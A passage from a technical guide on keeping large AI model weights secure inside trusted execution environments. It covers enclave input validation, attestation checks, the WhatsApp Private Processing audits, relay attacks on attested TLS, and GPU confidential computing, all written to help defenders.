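Suppose the buffer holds 2,048 bytes and the caller sends 5,000. The last 2,952 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which could be another key or an address the program will later jump to. If it is an address, the caller may gain control of the application.

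The code should compare the length with the size of the buffer before copying, and reject anything longer. The parser also needs its own checks, because the keys are in DER format, in which each field includes its own length. A 200-byte key could contain a field that gives its length as 60,000 bytes, so the parser must compare each field's length with the number of bytes left. In the two lines from `ta_sec_key`, the parser receives the buffer but not the length of the caller's data, so it cannot do this check.

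Niu and colleagues suspect that the developers either assumed the normal world had already cleaned the data or put simplicity and speed first. A check in the normal world doesn't protect against the host, which can remove it.

### An address inside the enclave

An SGX enclave shares an address space with the untrusted host application, so an address from the host can point inside or outside the enclave. Graphene-SGX, which runs unmodified Linux programs in enclaves, didn't check the addresses that the host supplied for a program's command-line arguments. In a test by Van Bulck and colleagues, a program written to print its arguments printed secrets from the enclave's memory instead.

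To prevent this, the enclave must check that the whole buffer, from its first byte to its last, lies outside enclave memory. Developers got this check wrong in several ways:

- **Partial overlap.** Google's Asylo rejected buffers that lay entirely inside the enclave. A buffer that began one byte before the enclave and continued into it would pass.
- **Overflow.** The check adds the length to the starting address to find the end of the buffer. Computer integers have a fixed size and wrap round when they exceed it, so with 8-bit numbers 250 + 10 = 4. A huge length can make a buffer inside the enclave appear to end below it.
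- **Use before the check.** Intel's development kit measured the length of a text string before it checked the string's address. It then rejected the call, but the measurement had already revealed, through a side channel, where the zero bytes were in enclave memory. The researchers used this to recover a complete AES key after an average of 881 encryptions.

Intel changed its development kit so that untrusted code passes the string's length along with the string. The enclave checks the memory range the string occupies, copies the string in and adds the zero byte that marks its end. Microsoft tried to adopt the same fix in its Open Enclave kit but left out the final zero byte, so enclave code could run past the end of the string. Memory errors like this are usually worse than the subtle leak the fix was meant to close.

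Most of the runtimes rejected a bad address and then let the host try again. Van Bulck and colleagues recommend destroying the secrets or halting at the first bad address, because only an attack or a bug would produce one. This does little harm to availability, since the host can switch the enclave off anyway. The rule shouldn't extend to malformed user requests, or any user could shut down the service.

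SGX developers don't have to write most of these checks by hand, because Intel's tool reads the interface file and generates code that validates addresses and copies the data into the enclave. However, developers can turn this protection off with the annotation `user_check`, usually for speed. Asylo used it 14 times, and several of those cases lacked a proper check. A reviewer can find such cases by searching the interface file for `user_check`, which takes a few seconds.

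### Data that changes after the check

Checking a value is useless if the host can change it before the enclave uses it. Suppose a length of 100 is stored in memory that the host and the enclave share. The enclave reads the length and accepts it, the host changes it to 5,000, and the enclave reads it again to decide how much to copy. An attacker on an ordinary operating system has very little time to make this change, but an SGX host can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and so make the change between the two reads.

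An enclave can defend against this in the way Trail of Bits recommended for LUKS2 headers, by copying the data into protected memory once, then checking and using only the copy. If the data contains an address, the enclave has to copy that address before checking it, and then copy whatever it points to. Graphene-SGX checked an address in the host's reply about a network connection but left the reply in outside memory, and later read the address from there again.

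TrustZone applications have the same weakness when they work directly on shared memory. *TÄMU* (2026), an emulator for trusted applications, can reproduce a known case of it.

A loader for 2 TB of weights might save time by not copying the ciphertext into enclave memory before processing it. But if its AES-GCM code reads a segment from shared memory once to check the tag and again to decrypt it, the host can swap the ciphertext between the two reads, and the enclave would decrypt data it never checked. Copying one segment at a time into enclave memory before checking it prevents this and uses little extra memory.

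### A number in place of an address

Most phone makers follow an interface standard for trusted applications from GlobalPlatform, an industry association. Each call to a trusted application carries up to four parameters. A parameter is either a pair of plain numbers or a memory reference (an address and a size). Both forms occupy the same bytes, and a separate field indicates which form the caller used.

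The application is supposed to compare that field with the type it expects. If it doesn't, a caller can send plain numbers in place of a memory reference. The application then treats those numbers as an address, which lets the caller choose which part of the application's memory to read or overwrite.

Busch and colleagues measured how often developers forget the check. They extracted 14,777 trusted applications from the firmware of 54 Android devices, covering 2016 to 2024. Many were versions or copies of the same program, leaving 336 distinct applications, of which 131 used the GlobalPlatform interface. The check had been missing in 33 of those 131 (25%). Fourteen of the 33 were still vulnerable in their latest version. Vendors had already fixed the other 19, ten of them without public notice.

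An automated tool flagged the flaws and the researchers confirmed them by hand, but the tool may have missed others. It also could not analyze encrypted firmware, such as recent versions from Huawei and Sony.

Busch and colleagues proposed that each application register the types it expects for every command, and that the TEE refuse any unregistered command. GlobalPlatform took up the idea, noting that developers had "often erroneously omitted" such validation.

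GlobalPlatform's *TEE API Call Validation* (2024), a draft for public review, allows more checks than the researchers' proposal. A developer can also declare minimum and maximum sizes, list the permitted callers, and have the TEE isolate shared buffers so that the caller can't change them during the call. But the extension is optional for TEE makers, and an application that never registers a policy gets no checks, whereas under the researchers' proposal the TEE would refuse every call to it.

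The draft's default values also need care. The TEE isolates shared buffers by default, which is safe, but it accepts any size if the developer doesn't set a maximum. The developer of `ta_sec_key` could therefore register the right type and still have the overflow.

GlobalPlatform planned to add the extension as an option to its core standard, the *TEE Internal Core API Specification*, but the latest version's list of changes doesn't include it. Developers should ask their TEE vendor whether it supports the extension and keep their own checks in the meantime.

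*MATEE* (2026) treats address and type errors as solved in OP-TEE, the open-source TrustZone system, because each call states its types and the application verifies them. This protection depends on the application performing the check. When Busch and colleagues removed it from one of OP-TEE's own applications, standard OP-TEE did not stop the attack. *MATEE* addresses a different error, in which a client program presents the identification number of another client's resource. An inference server that stores conversations by number also has to check that the requested conversation belongs to the client asking for it.

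Correcting the code may not be enough either. MediaTek promptly fixed a type error in an application that it supplies for Xiaomi phones. *Not To Be Trusted*, presented in December 2025, describes how researchers loaded the old version on a Redmi Note 11S, which accepted it because the old version's signature was still valid. They then took over the phone's entire secure world, which would have exposed any model in another trusted application. The phone needed to block the old version, just as a KMS must stop accepting a retired enclave.

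### Replies from the host

An enclave also receives data when it asks the host to do something. For example, programs often send a long message in pieces. The program asks the operating system to write some bytes, the system reports how many it wrote, and the program continues from that point. If a hostile host reports writing more bytes than it was given, the program skips ahead and may send whatever lies beyond the message in memory. Van Bulck and colleagues demonstrated this with SGX-LKL, another system for running unmodified Linux programs in enclaves. Researchers call such false replies Iago attacks, after the treacherous adviser in *Othello*.

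Microsoft's Open Enclave had a related flaw in its attestation code. This code requested the size of a report from the host, reserved that much memory, and then requested the report itself. The code accepted the size in the second reply even if it was larger than the first. In a test, the enclave leaked up to 10 kB of its memory, enough to hold more than 300 keys of 32 bytes.

The enclave can catch these false replies by comparing each one with its request. The number of bytes written can't exceed the number sent, and a report can't be larger than the memory reserved for it. Other replies are harder to judge, because a false time or a predictable "random" number can look plausible. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers on randomness and time.

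Data leaving the enclave can leak secrets by accident. Compilers insert unused bytes between the fields of a data structure to align the fields in memory, and those bytes may still contain old secrets. If the enclave copies the structure to the host, it copies those bytes too. Clearing the whole structure before filling it in prevents this.

### Parsers inside the inference server

In the running example's confidential virtual machine, the guest's kernel and drivers handle most of the addresses and replies that come from the host. The inference server is exposed mainly through the files and messages it parses.

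| Input | Who could make it hostile | Main check | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | Any user, including host staff with an account | Limits on size, format and number of tokens | Bugs that a permitted request can trigger |
| Model and tokenizer files | The host, if no signature covers them | Signed manifest, checked before parsing | An intruder in the developer's build system |
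| Network replies | The host, or the server at the other end | Authenticated connection and size limits | Bugs in the connection software, or a compromised server |

These parsers are often large libraries that run in the same process as the code that handles the weights. A memory error in any of them can give an attacker access to everything the process can reach, so a bug in an image decoder can be as dangerous as one in the decryption code. Even if the weights have moved to the GPU, the process may be able to copy them back.

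#### Model and tokenizer files

The developer can sign these files, so the enclave should verify them before any parser opens them. The manifest has to include the tokenizer files, which define how the server splits text into tokens. These files are tiny next to 2 TB of weights and easy to forget, but a host that can replace one can feed malicious data to the parser that reads it.

The format of model files also matters. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit of the system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, found that the servers stored and loaded models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format whose files can run code when a program loads them. Anyone who can alter such a file before the enclave loads it could run their own code inside the enclave, where the data is decrypted.

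Trail of Bits reports that its 12-week audit produced 28 findings, eight of them of high severity. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on a separate review that included the inference services. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta has patched the flaws that broke the system's privacy promises. WhatsApp's enclaves are meant to protect messages, but the same kind of flaw in the running example would expose the weights.

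A format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout is safer than pickle, but its parser still needs checks. Suppose a file describes a table of 65,536 by 65,536 weights, and the loader multiplies the two dimensions as 32-bit integers. The product, 2^32, is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to zero. The loader therefore reserves no memory for the weights, but still tries to write more than four billion of them. The loader should use arithmetic that detects overflow and compare the result with the size of the file.

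#### User requests

A signed request can still be malicious, because the sender may be the attacker. Encrypting the connection between user and enclave doesn't prevent the hosting company from sending malicious requests, because its staff can open an account like anyone else.

The server should limit the size of a request before parsing it, then check the parsed values. For example, a language model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table of weights. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and the server accepts token number 900,000 from a user, the lookup may read memory far beyond the table. The server can prevent this with one comparison per token, to check that the number is within the vocabulary's range.

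#### Network replies

The enclave's connection to the KMS passes through the host, which can alter, delay or repeat the traffic. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) covers passive and active attacks on this channel, and warns that connecting an enclave to an outside service creates new threats even when the same provider supplies both. Authentication lets the enclave detect altered messages, but the library that performs it has to parse some of the host's data first, so it needs prompt updates. The enclave should also limit the length of every reply, including those from its own KMS.

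### Memory-safe languages and smaller images

Rust and other memory-safe languages check array accesses that C leaves unchecked. In safe Rust, the oversized copy in `ta_sec_key` would stop the program instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. A malicious caller could still crash the service, but a crash is much less harmful than theft of the weights.

Rust's safety guarantees end where the program handles raw addresses from the host. Fortanix wrote its SGX development kit in Rust and created a data type that checks these addresses automatically. Van Bulck and colleagues found an integer overflow in the check. By default, Rust detects overflows in debug builds but not in production builds, so an error caught in testing could go undetected in the released program. The developers have since corrected the check.

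A memory-safe language doesn't prevent a parser from following dangerous instructions as designed. Python is memory-safe, but loading a pickle file can still run code contained in the file. Most inference servers written in Python also call C or C++ libraries for heavy arithmetic, and a memory error there can bypass Python's protection. Rewriting the whole server in Rust would be a huge job, so a developer could start with the code that reads requests and files.

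Shrinking the guest image removes parsers that the service doesn't need. A text-only server can omit image decoders, and a server that loads one model format doesn't need code for five others. Unused drivers should also be removed, because the host decides which virtual devices to present to the guest. But the server still needs its request parser, which is the one that strangers can reach. Small programs have flaws too. *A Tale of Two Worlds* found unchecked addresses even in Sancus, a research TEE for 16-bit embedded processors.

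Developers can reduce the damage from the remaining bugs by separating the parsers from the weights. One process or enclave could receive requests and convert them to token numbers, without access to the data key or the GPU. A second would accept only a short list of these numbers in a fixed format, check each one and run the model. An attacker who took over the first could read users' prompts but would need another flaw to reach the weights.

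## Verifying what runs in the enclave and who is connected to it

Input checks protect the weights only if the enclave is running the program that contains those checks, and the host could launch a different program. Attestation lets a verifier detect this. For model weights, the verifier is the KMS. In WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on private messages in AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines, the verifier is the user's phone. Two security firms audited Private Processing in 2025 and found flaws in most parts of its attestation.

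### What a verifier has to check

A valid signature on an attestation report shows that a genuine chip produced the report, but the verifier must check five other things before trusting the enclave.

| Check | Question | What the host gains if the verifier skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | Did a key that the chip maker certified sign the report? | It can write any report it likes, without an enclave |
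| Measurement | Is this software on the approved list? | It can run its own program on genuine hardware and receive the key |
| Debug flag | Is debugging off? | It can run the approved program and read its memory |
| Patch level | Is the chip's firmware recent enough? | It can use old firmware with a known flaw |
| Freshness | Does the report contain the verifier's nonce? | It can reuse the report of an enclave it once broke into |
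| Link to the connection | Does the report belong to this connection? | It can present another machine's report as its own |

Each AMD chip has its own signing key, for which AMD issues a certificate valid for seven years. The verifier traces the certificate through an intermediate key to AMD's root key, which it stores in advance. AMD can revoke the intermediate key but not the certificate of a single chip (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, the report of NCC Group's audit). To reject a chip whose key has leaked, a verifier therefore has to keep its own list of chips to accept or refuse.

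The debug flag is easy to overlook because SEV-SNP reports it separately from the measurement, in a field called the guest policy. If the policy allows debugging, the host can have the chip's firmware decrypt the guest's memory, even though the software and its measurement are the same as in production. A KMS that compared only measurements would send the data key to such a guest, and the host could then read the key. Intel's SGX and TDX also report the flag separately. An AWS Nitro enclave in debug mode reports zeros in place of its measurements, so the KMS will reject it unless a developer approved zeros for a test and forgot to remove them. WhatsApp's client correctly required debugging to be off.

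The hardware measures only what it loads at launch. In Private Processing, this is the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and a small startup file system, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026). The startup code then checks the hash of the main file system, which contains an attestation agent that checks the application's containers. Each stage has to verify the next before running it, and the last stage depends entirely on the guest's own software. In the full report of the Trail of Bits audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025), Hess, Hussain and colleagues warned that an application that broke out of its container could produce reports with false measurements of that container.

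A verifier must also reject incomplete evidence. A WhatsApp server shows that an image was approved by sending a proof that Meta has registered the image's measurement in a public log. An early version of the client checked this proof if the server sent one, but otherwise printed a message and continued. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that an attacker could therefore run modified firmware by leaving out the proof. A KMS with the same flaw would release the weight key to any program on genuine AMD hardware. Hess and colleagues found a related flaw inside the virtual machine, where a failed check of the server's files did not reliably stop the main service from starting. Meta has fixed both flaws.

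Ordinary tests rarely find such flaws, because they check that the connection works with valid evidence. Trail of Bits recommends negative tests, in which the developer leaves out data or sends malicious data, and believes these tests could have caught many of WhatsApp's problems.

### The WhatsApp audits

In Private Processing, a phone sends its request to a virtual machine called the orchestrator, which passes it to other virtual machines that run language models on GPUs. The threat model includes attacks by Meta's own engineers, including those with physical access to the hosts. Trail of Bits finished its report in August 2025 and discussed the lessons publicly in April 2026. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four, and left open eight of low or informational severity. NCC Group made 21 findings, three of medium risk and the rest lower.

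Most of the eight findings that Trail of Bits rated high would be just as dangerous for the 2 TB model.

| High-severity finding | Fixed? | What the same flaw could do to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables loaded after the measurement | Yes | The host's code runs inside the enclave and reads the data key |
| Device tables outside the measurement | Yes | The host alters the kernel before the key arrives |
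| Patch level taken from the report | Yes | Old firmware forges a report, and the KMS sends the key outside any enclave |
| Reports without freshness | Yes | A private key stolen once keeps working |
| Any registered image accepted | Yes | The data key goes to a genuine enclave built for another purpose |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | Yes | The weights go to an impostor device |
| Any AMD chip accepted | Partly | A signing key extracted from one chip anywhere can satisfy the KMS |
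| Image not reproducible | Partly | Outsiders can't confirm that the approved image keeps the weights inside |

Several of the lesser findings concern the anonymity of users and have no equivalent for weights.

#### Environment variables

When a WhatsApp virtual machine started, it copied configuration files from a disk image that the host supplied. One file set environment variables, which are settings that programs read at startup. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` names a library to load before a program's own code runs. An engineer with access to the host could put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as a `.json` file, and set `LD_PRELOAD` to its location. The library would run with full privileges, and attestation would still pass because the measurement did not cover the disk.

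The simplest fix would be to measure the file, but Meta couldn't easily do that because the file contains details of Meta's internal network, which can change quickly. Instead, the virtual machine now treats the file as untrusted. It accepts only a fixed list of variables, and each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes.

Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits rated the flaw in this file high because it let the host run code, while Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low and described the danger as unnoticed changes to network addresses and port numbers. Bakos Lang's team had looked at what the file was for, while the Trail of Bits team had also checked what other instructions the program reading it would carry out. A developer who lists the unmeasured inputs of an inference server should check what else each one could make the program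 reading it do.

Even a file's name can create a security risk. The script that copied WhatsApp's files listed their names one per line, so it treated a file with a line break in its name as two files. One of these could end up in a location the developers had not approved. Hess and colleagues saw no immediate way to exploit this, but a small change to the script could have let the host replace a system program.

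#### Device tables

A computer's firmware gives the operating system ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can include small programs that the operating system runs while setting up a device. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor provides these tables, and WhatsApp's measurement did not include them.

To test the attack, the Trail of Bits team wrote a table for an invented device, with a setup program that stored a test value at a chosen address in the guest's memory. The team then found the value there from inside the guest. A hostile table could read memory in the same way. In the running example, the guest processes these tables while it starts, before the weights are in memory. But a host that can write to the kernel's memory can plant code there and wait for the key.

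Meta replaced the bootloader with one based on Google's Project Oak. The measurement now includes the hash of the expected tables, and the bootloader checks the host's tables against that hash.

The hypervisor could also offer the guest a virtual network card, which the guest activated automatically. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated this flaw medium severity because private data could leave through the card and the host could attack the card's driver. Such a card would also let model weights bypass any limit on outgoing traffic that the developer had built into the guest. Meta now blocks these cards.

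#### Patch levels

An attestation report includes the version of the security firmware that produced it. WhatsApp's client checked this version against a minimum, but an attacker who had taken over an old version could make it report a newer one.

AMD's design has a defence against this, which the client didn't use. The chip derives its signing key from a secret inside the chip and the firmware version, so every version has a different key. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. AMD's certificate for each key also includes the version. If compromised old firmware puts a newer version number in the report, that number won't match the certificate for the key that signed it. The client now checks that the version numbers in the certificate match those in the report and meet the minimum.

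Both firms found this flaw. Trail of Bits rated its severity and difficulty high, while NCC Group, which combines impact and difficulty in one score, rated it low. NCC Group also rated the missing proof low. A developer reading an audit of an inference system should therefore not skip the low-risk findings.

#### Replayed reports and old images

WhatsApp's reports originally contained a hash of the server's public key, but no value chosen by the phone. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could exploit this. The engineers would buy an AMD server, run WhatsApp's genuine image on it and extract the image's private key with a physical attack. They would then install a machine in Meta's network that intercepts requests using the old report and the stolen key. The physical attack would have to succeed only once, on an unguarded machine, and the interception could then continue indefinitely.

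The servers replaced their key pair every five minutes, but the certificates were valid for a year. Meta first shortened the certificates' validity to 10 minutes, then added a nonce from the phone to each report so an old report no longer matches.

A fresh report can still come from an old program. The proofs of registration contained a date, but the client did not check it, so the host could have run a vulnerable old image indefinitely. The same problem arises when a KMS still accepts a retired enclave. Proofs now expire. The virtual machines need a clock to enforce this, but the host normally controls a guest's clock, so the phone sends its own time with each request and the virtual machine uses whichever time is later. By October 2026, Meta had added a time counter that the hypervisor cannot influence. The guest sets this counter at startup from an authenticated time server. Meta also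 publishes a list of revoked images every three hours, and each list expires after 24 hours.

The owner of model weights has an easier job than WhatsApp, because the KMS has its own clock and the owner can remove an old measurement immediately. An update to the WhatsApp client can take up to three months to reach users' devices, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues.

#### The wrong genuine enclave

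WhatsApp's client also failed to check which service a registered image belonged to. An attacker who controlled the network could redirect a request to another of Meta's enclaves, perhaps a later one that handled only public data and recorded everything it received. The attestation would pass because the enclave was genuine. Meta now gives each service its own namespace in the log, and the client accepts only the namespaces it expects.

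A KMS needs a similar rule if one company runs several kinds of enclave. It should release the key for the 2 TB model only to that model's inference server, because a general list of approved measurements might also include a test server that writes its memory to a log.

### Checking who is calling

Attestation usually protects the party that connects to an enclave, but the enclave may also need to verify the caller. Some of the GitHub projects that Niu and colleagues reviewed lacked this check. In WhatsApp's system, the phone verifies the orchestrator and the orchestrator verifies the model servers, but the model servers do not verify the orchestrator.

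Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an attack on this arrangement. The attacker briefly replaces the orchestrator with a hostile program, uses it to break into a model server, and then restores the real orchestrator. The real orchestrator checks the model server's attestation, which still passes because the measurement describes the software as it was at launch. It then sends users' messages to the compromised server. The attack needs an exploitable flaw in the model server, so they say these servers must be able to withstand hostile requests.

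The missing check can matter more when protecting weights. If a developer puts the request parser in one enclave and the weights in another, but the second enclave accepts connections from anyone, the host can bypass the parser and attack the second enclave directly. The second enclave should require an attestation from its caller and accept only the parser's measurement. The check matters even more when one enclave passes the data key to others, because without it the host could get the key by requesting it.

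### Relay attacks on attested TLS

Phones running WhatsApp communicate with its enclaves over attested TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange random values and temporary public keys and use them to calculate a shared secret. The server signs the exchange with the private key that belongs to its certificate. Both sides then use the secret to derive the keys that will encrypt their data.

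In many attested versions of TLS, the server sends its attestation report along with its certificate, during the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, argue that this order is unsafe, because the report leaves the enclave before the keys for the data exist. An attacker between the client and the enclave can exploit the gap with a relay attack:

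1. The client connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be the enclave, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker opens a connection to a genuine enclave and passes on the nonce.
3. The enclave returns a genuine report that contains the nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the report and completes the handshake with the client itself.
5. The client finds nothing wrong with the report, and encrypts its data with keys that the attacker knows.

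A nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but the attacker can still relay a new one, because the enclave produces a report for anyone who requests it.

#### Seven bindings that failed

A developer can try to prevent a relay by putting a value in the report that ties it to the connection. Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet tested seven such bindings with ProVerif, a program that takes a description of a protocol and tries to prove that it is secure or to find an attack. Four were single values:

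- the client's TLS nonce, which is the random value in the client's first handshake message
- a separate nonce for the attestation
- the server's public key
- an "early exporter", a value that TLS can calculate before the two sides share a secret

The other three were combinations of the last three values. All seven failed. The team's paper passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a European security conference.

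Some of the attacks require a private key as well as a position on the network. If the report contains the hash of the enclave's public key, the server has to sign the handshake with the matching private key, so the attacker cannot complete step 4 without it. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) states this condition. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-33697, also describes relay attacks "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys".

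Bakos Lang and colleagues found that WhatsApp's virtual machine wrote this private key unencrypted to its file system, where an intruder in the machine could copy it. Meta accepted the risk because the key was short-lived and existed only in memory. The attacker might also be able to predict a key. Sardar and colleagues mention virtual machines that repeat their random numbers after being cloned or restored to an old state, and a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success.

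The danger depends largely on how long a key stays in use. If an enclave keeps one key for months, a single leak lets the attacker relay connections for months. If it makes a new key for each connection, the attacker has to steal or predict that key during the handshake. An attacker who could do that regularly could probably take the data directly from the enclave, unless the weakness is poor randomness.

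CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues note that several attacks on the hardware have lower scores, and conclude that attested TLS is currently one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because some physical attacks on the same chips have no score, and chip makers exclude such attacks from their threat models. The ProVerif result is much stronger evidence that the protocol needs to change.

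#### Meta's design after the audit

Meta fixed the problem of replayed reports by including the client's TLS nonce in the report, and Hess and colleagues, who had reported the problem, accepted this as a full solution. Sardar wrote in March 2026 that the audit had missed the relay attacks and had used no formal methods. Sardar also claimed, without explaining why, that a TLS nonce fails to make the report fresh. The phone picks a new random value for each connection, so the nonce does seem to rule out simply replaying a recorded report, and the relay is the more serious objection.

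Sardar's message listed Meta's binding as the TLS nonce alone. By September, Sardar and colleagues had reclassified Meta's updated specification as combining a nonce with the server's public key, another of the seven failed bindings. Meta's October 2026 edition fits this later classification. The report contains a hash of the public key and, through a second hash, a nonce from the client's first message. Meta describes no later step in the phone's verification that ties the report to the keys agreed in the handshake.

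The October design reduces the risk by having the attestation agent generate a new key pair for each request, whereas the servers in the 2025 audit used each pair for five minutes. A relay attack on Private Processing still seems possible in principle, but only for someone who can obtain a private key almost as soon as the enclave has generated it.

#### Replies from other projects

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. Responses since then have ranged from new advisories to complete withdrawal:

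| Project | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI | Acknowledged the attack in February and published an advisory in March |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| The draft specification behind that implementation | Withdrawn by its authors in July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisory in July; still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |
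| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September |

The disclosure timeline in Sardar and colleagues' draft records no acknowledgement from Meta.

Further checks of these projects exposed simpler errors. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an AMD report with an empty or missing binding field. This flaw scored 9.1, higher than the relay attack, and resembles the missing proof in WhatsApp's client. Edgeless Systems disclosed that its automatically generated policies did not detect every substituted container image, which is a failure to check the measurement.

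Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that press coverage exaggerated the problem. The enclave's memory is still isolated and its reports are still genuine. The flaw is in how one kind of protocol combines a report with a connection. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the researchers' own account supports this description.

### Binding the report after the handshake

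Sardar and colleagues want developers to postpone attestation until after the handshake. By then, the client and server share a secret, and TLS lets both derive an extra value, called an exporter, from it. The enclave puts this value in its report, and the client compares it with the value it derived itself.

This defeats the relay because the attacker has separate connections with the client and the enclave, each with its own secret and therefore its own exporter value. The enclave's report contains the value for its connection with the attacker, which doesn't match the client's. A stolen certificate key doesn't help, since the exporter value also depends on the temporary keys from the handshake. The enclave must calculate the value itself, because if it accepts one from whoever requests the report, the attacker can supply the client's value and the relay will work.

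Trail of Bits now similarly recommends that the report cover a value derived from the record of the handshake, and points to a draft internet standard, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. Sardar co-wrote the draft and so has some stake in the outcome, but the seven bindings fail whichever replacement developers choose.

The change adds a delay to each connection, because the client has to complete the handshake, wait for the report and check it before sending anything secret. Sardar also proposed a repair that keeps attestation inside the handshake by changing one of its signed messages. This repair ties the report to the keys that protect the handshake, but not to the later keys that protect the data.

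### When the KMS is the party deceived

A successful relay against a phone exposes the messages one user sends over that connection. Against a KMS, it could expose the entire model, because the hosting company needs to receive the data key only once. The company also carries all traffic between the enclave and the KMS, as a relay requires.

The formal results do not apply directly to key release. Sardar and colleagues modelled protocols in which the server attests to the client, whereas in key release the enclave normally connects to the KMS as a client and attests to the server. The researchers make no claims about that arrangement. In both cases, however, the developer needs to know who can read the reply to a genuine report.

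| How the KMS sends the data key | The host relays a genuine report | The host also has the private key that matches the report |
|---|---|---|
| Over a connection that the report is not tied to | The host gets the data key | The host gets the data key |
| Encrypted to the public key in the report | The host cannot open the reply | The host gets the data key |
| Over a connection tied to the report after the handshake | The KMS refuses | The KMS refuses |

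In the first design, the host opens its own connection to the KMS, passes the nonce to a real enclave and returns the enclave's report. Everything in the report is correct, so the KMS sends the data key to the host. The host can then forward the key to the enclave, which starts normally. The KMS log shows an ordinary release to approved software.

Attested key release usually follows the second design, so the host gains nothing by simply relaying messages. The weak point is the enclave's temporary private key. The enclave should generate a new key pair for each request and keep the private key out of files. If it reuses one pair every time it renews its access, a leak of the private key between renewals lets the host decrypt the next reply and any earlier reply it obtained.

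Combining the second and third designs is safer than using either alone. The KMS then rejects a connection from the host even if the host has stolen the temporary key. The encryption also keeps the model owner's network administrators from reading the data key if the connection ends at a load balancer in front of the KMS.

Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave, giving it a shared secret if it passes, and using that secret to set up all later connections. This works well for traffic between enclaves, because a machine that never received the secret cannot join. But the article does not explain how the first secret reaches the right enclave, and that delivery is a key release. If the KMS sends the secret over a connection not tied to the enclave's attestation report, the host can relay the report, obtain the secret and join the private network as though it were an enclave.

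## Running the model on a GPU

Once the KMS has released the data key and the enclave has decrypted the weights, the enclave has to run the model. Ordinary processors are slow at this. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, found that a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 14 times slower inside an Intel TDX virtual machine than on an unprotected GPU. The 2 TB model is more than 300 times larger, so its weights have to leave the CPU enclave for GPUs. The builder can choose among three arrangements:

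| Arrangement | What the GPU holds | What protects the weights there |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU with its own TEE | Plain weights | The GPU's access controls and encrypted connections |
| An ordinary GPU attached to a CPU enclave | Plain weights | Nothing that stops the host |
| Split execution | Disguised weights | A secret transformation that only the enclave can undo |

A GPU with its own TEE is the right choice wherever one is available. Researchers developed split execution mainly for phones, PCs and servers that lack such GPUs. A developer could easily run the model on an ordinary GPU by mistake, because the model would still work normally and the CPU enclave's attestation would still pass.

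### A GPU with its own TEE

A GPU cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the weights have to pass through memory that the host can also read. The GPU driver runs inside the enclave and encrypts the weights before putting them in this shared memory. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards, and decrypts it on arrival. The driver and the GPU set up a separate key for this encryption, so the data key from the KMS can stay in the CPU enclave.

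*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The PCIe encryption covers both the data and the programs the GPU runs. Once the weights arrive, however, they are stored in the GPU's memory as plaintext. The hardware controls who may read that memory but does not encrypt it, because the GPU rereads the weights on every pass through the model and decrypting them each time would be too slow.

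The CPU enclave's memory, by contrast, is encrypted. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probes the GPU's hardware or bypasses its firmware could still recover plain weights. This risk matters most when the GPU is on a customer's premises. The GPU's isolation may also depend on the CPU's, as Thiergart and colleagues found with Blackwell, so a host that breaks into the CPU enclave could gain access to the GPU.

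#### What the KMS should check

The CPU's attestation report does not cover the GPU, so the host could substitute an impostor device, as in the flaw that Meta fixed in WhatsApp's Private Processing. Before it releases the data key, the KMS should have evidence that:

- each GPU is genuine and has its confidential mode switched on, since the same GPU can also run without it
- debugging and developer modes are off
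- the GPU's firmware is on the approved list, and the driver is part of the measured enclave image
- encryption is on for the links between GPUs, if the model uses more than one
- every GPU that will hold part of the model has passed these checks with a fresh nonce.

A valid report is not enough, because the host might have taken it from a GPU in another machine. The host can also reset a GPU while the service is running. The enclave should then treat the GPU as a new device and repeat the checks before sending it any weights.

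#### Models that need many GPUs

The weights of the 2 TB model would need at least 11 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, before counting the memory for users' conversations. A typical server holds eight GPUs, so the model has to run on several servers or on a larger system that connects a whole rack of GPUs.

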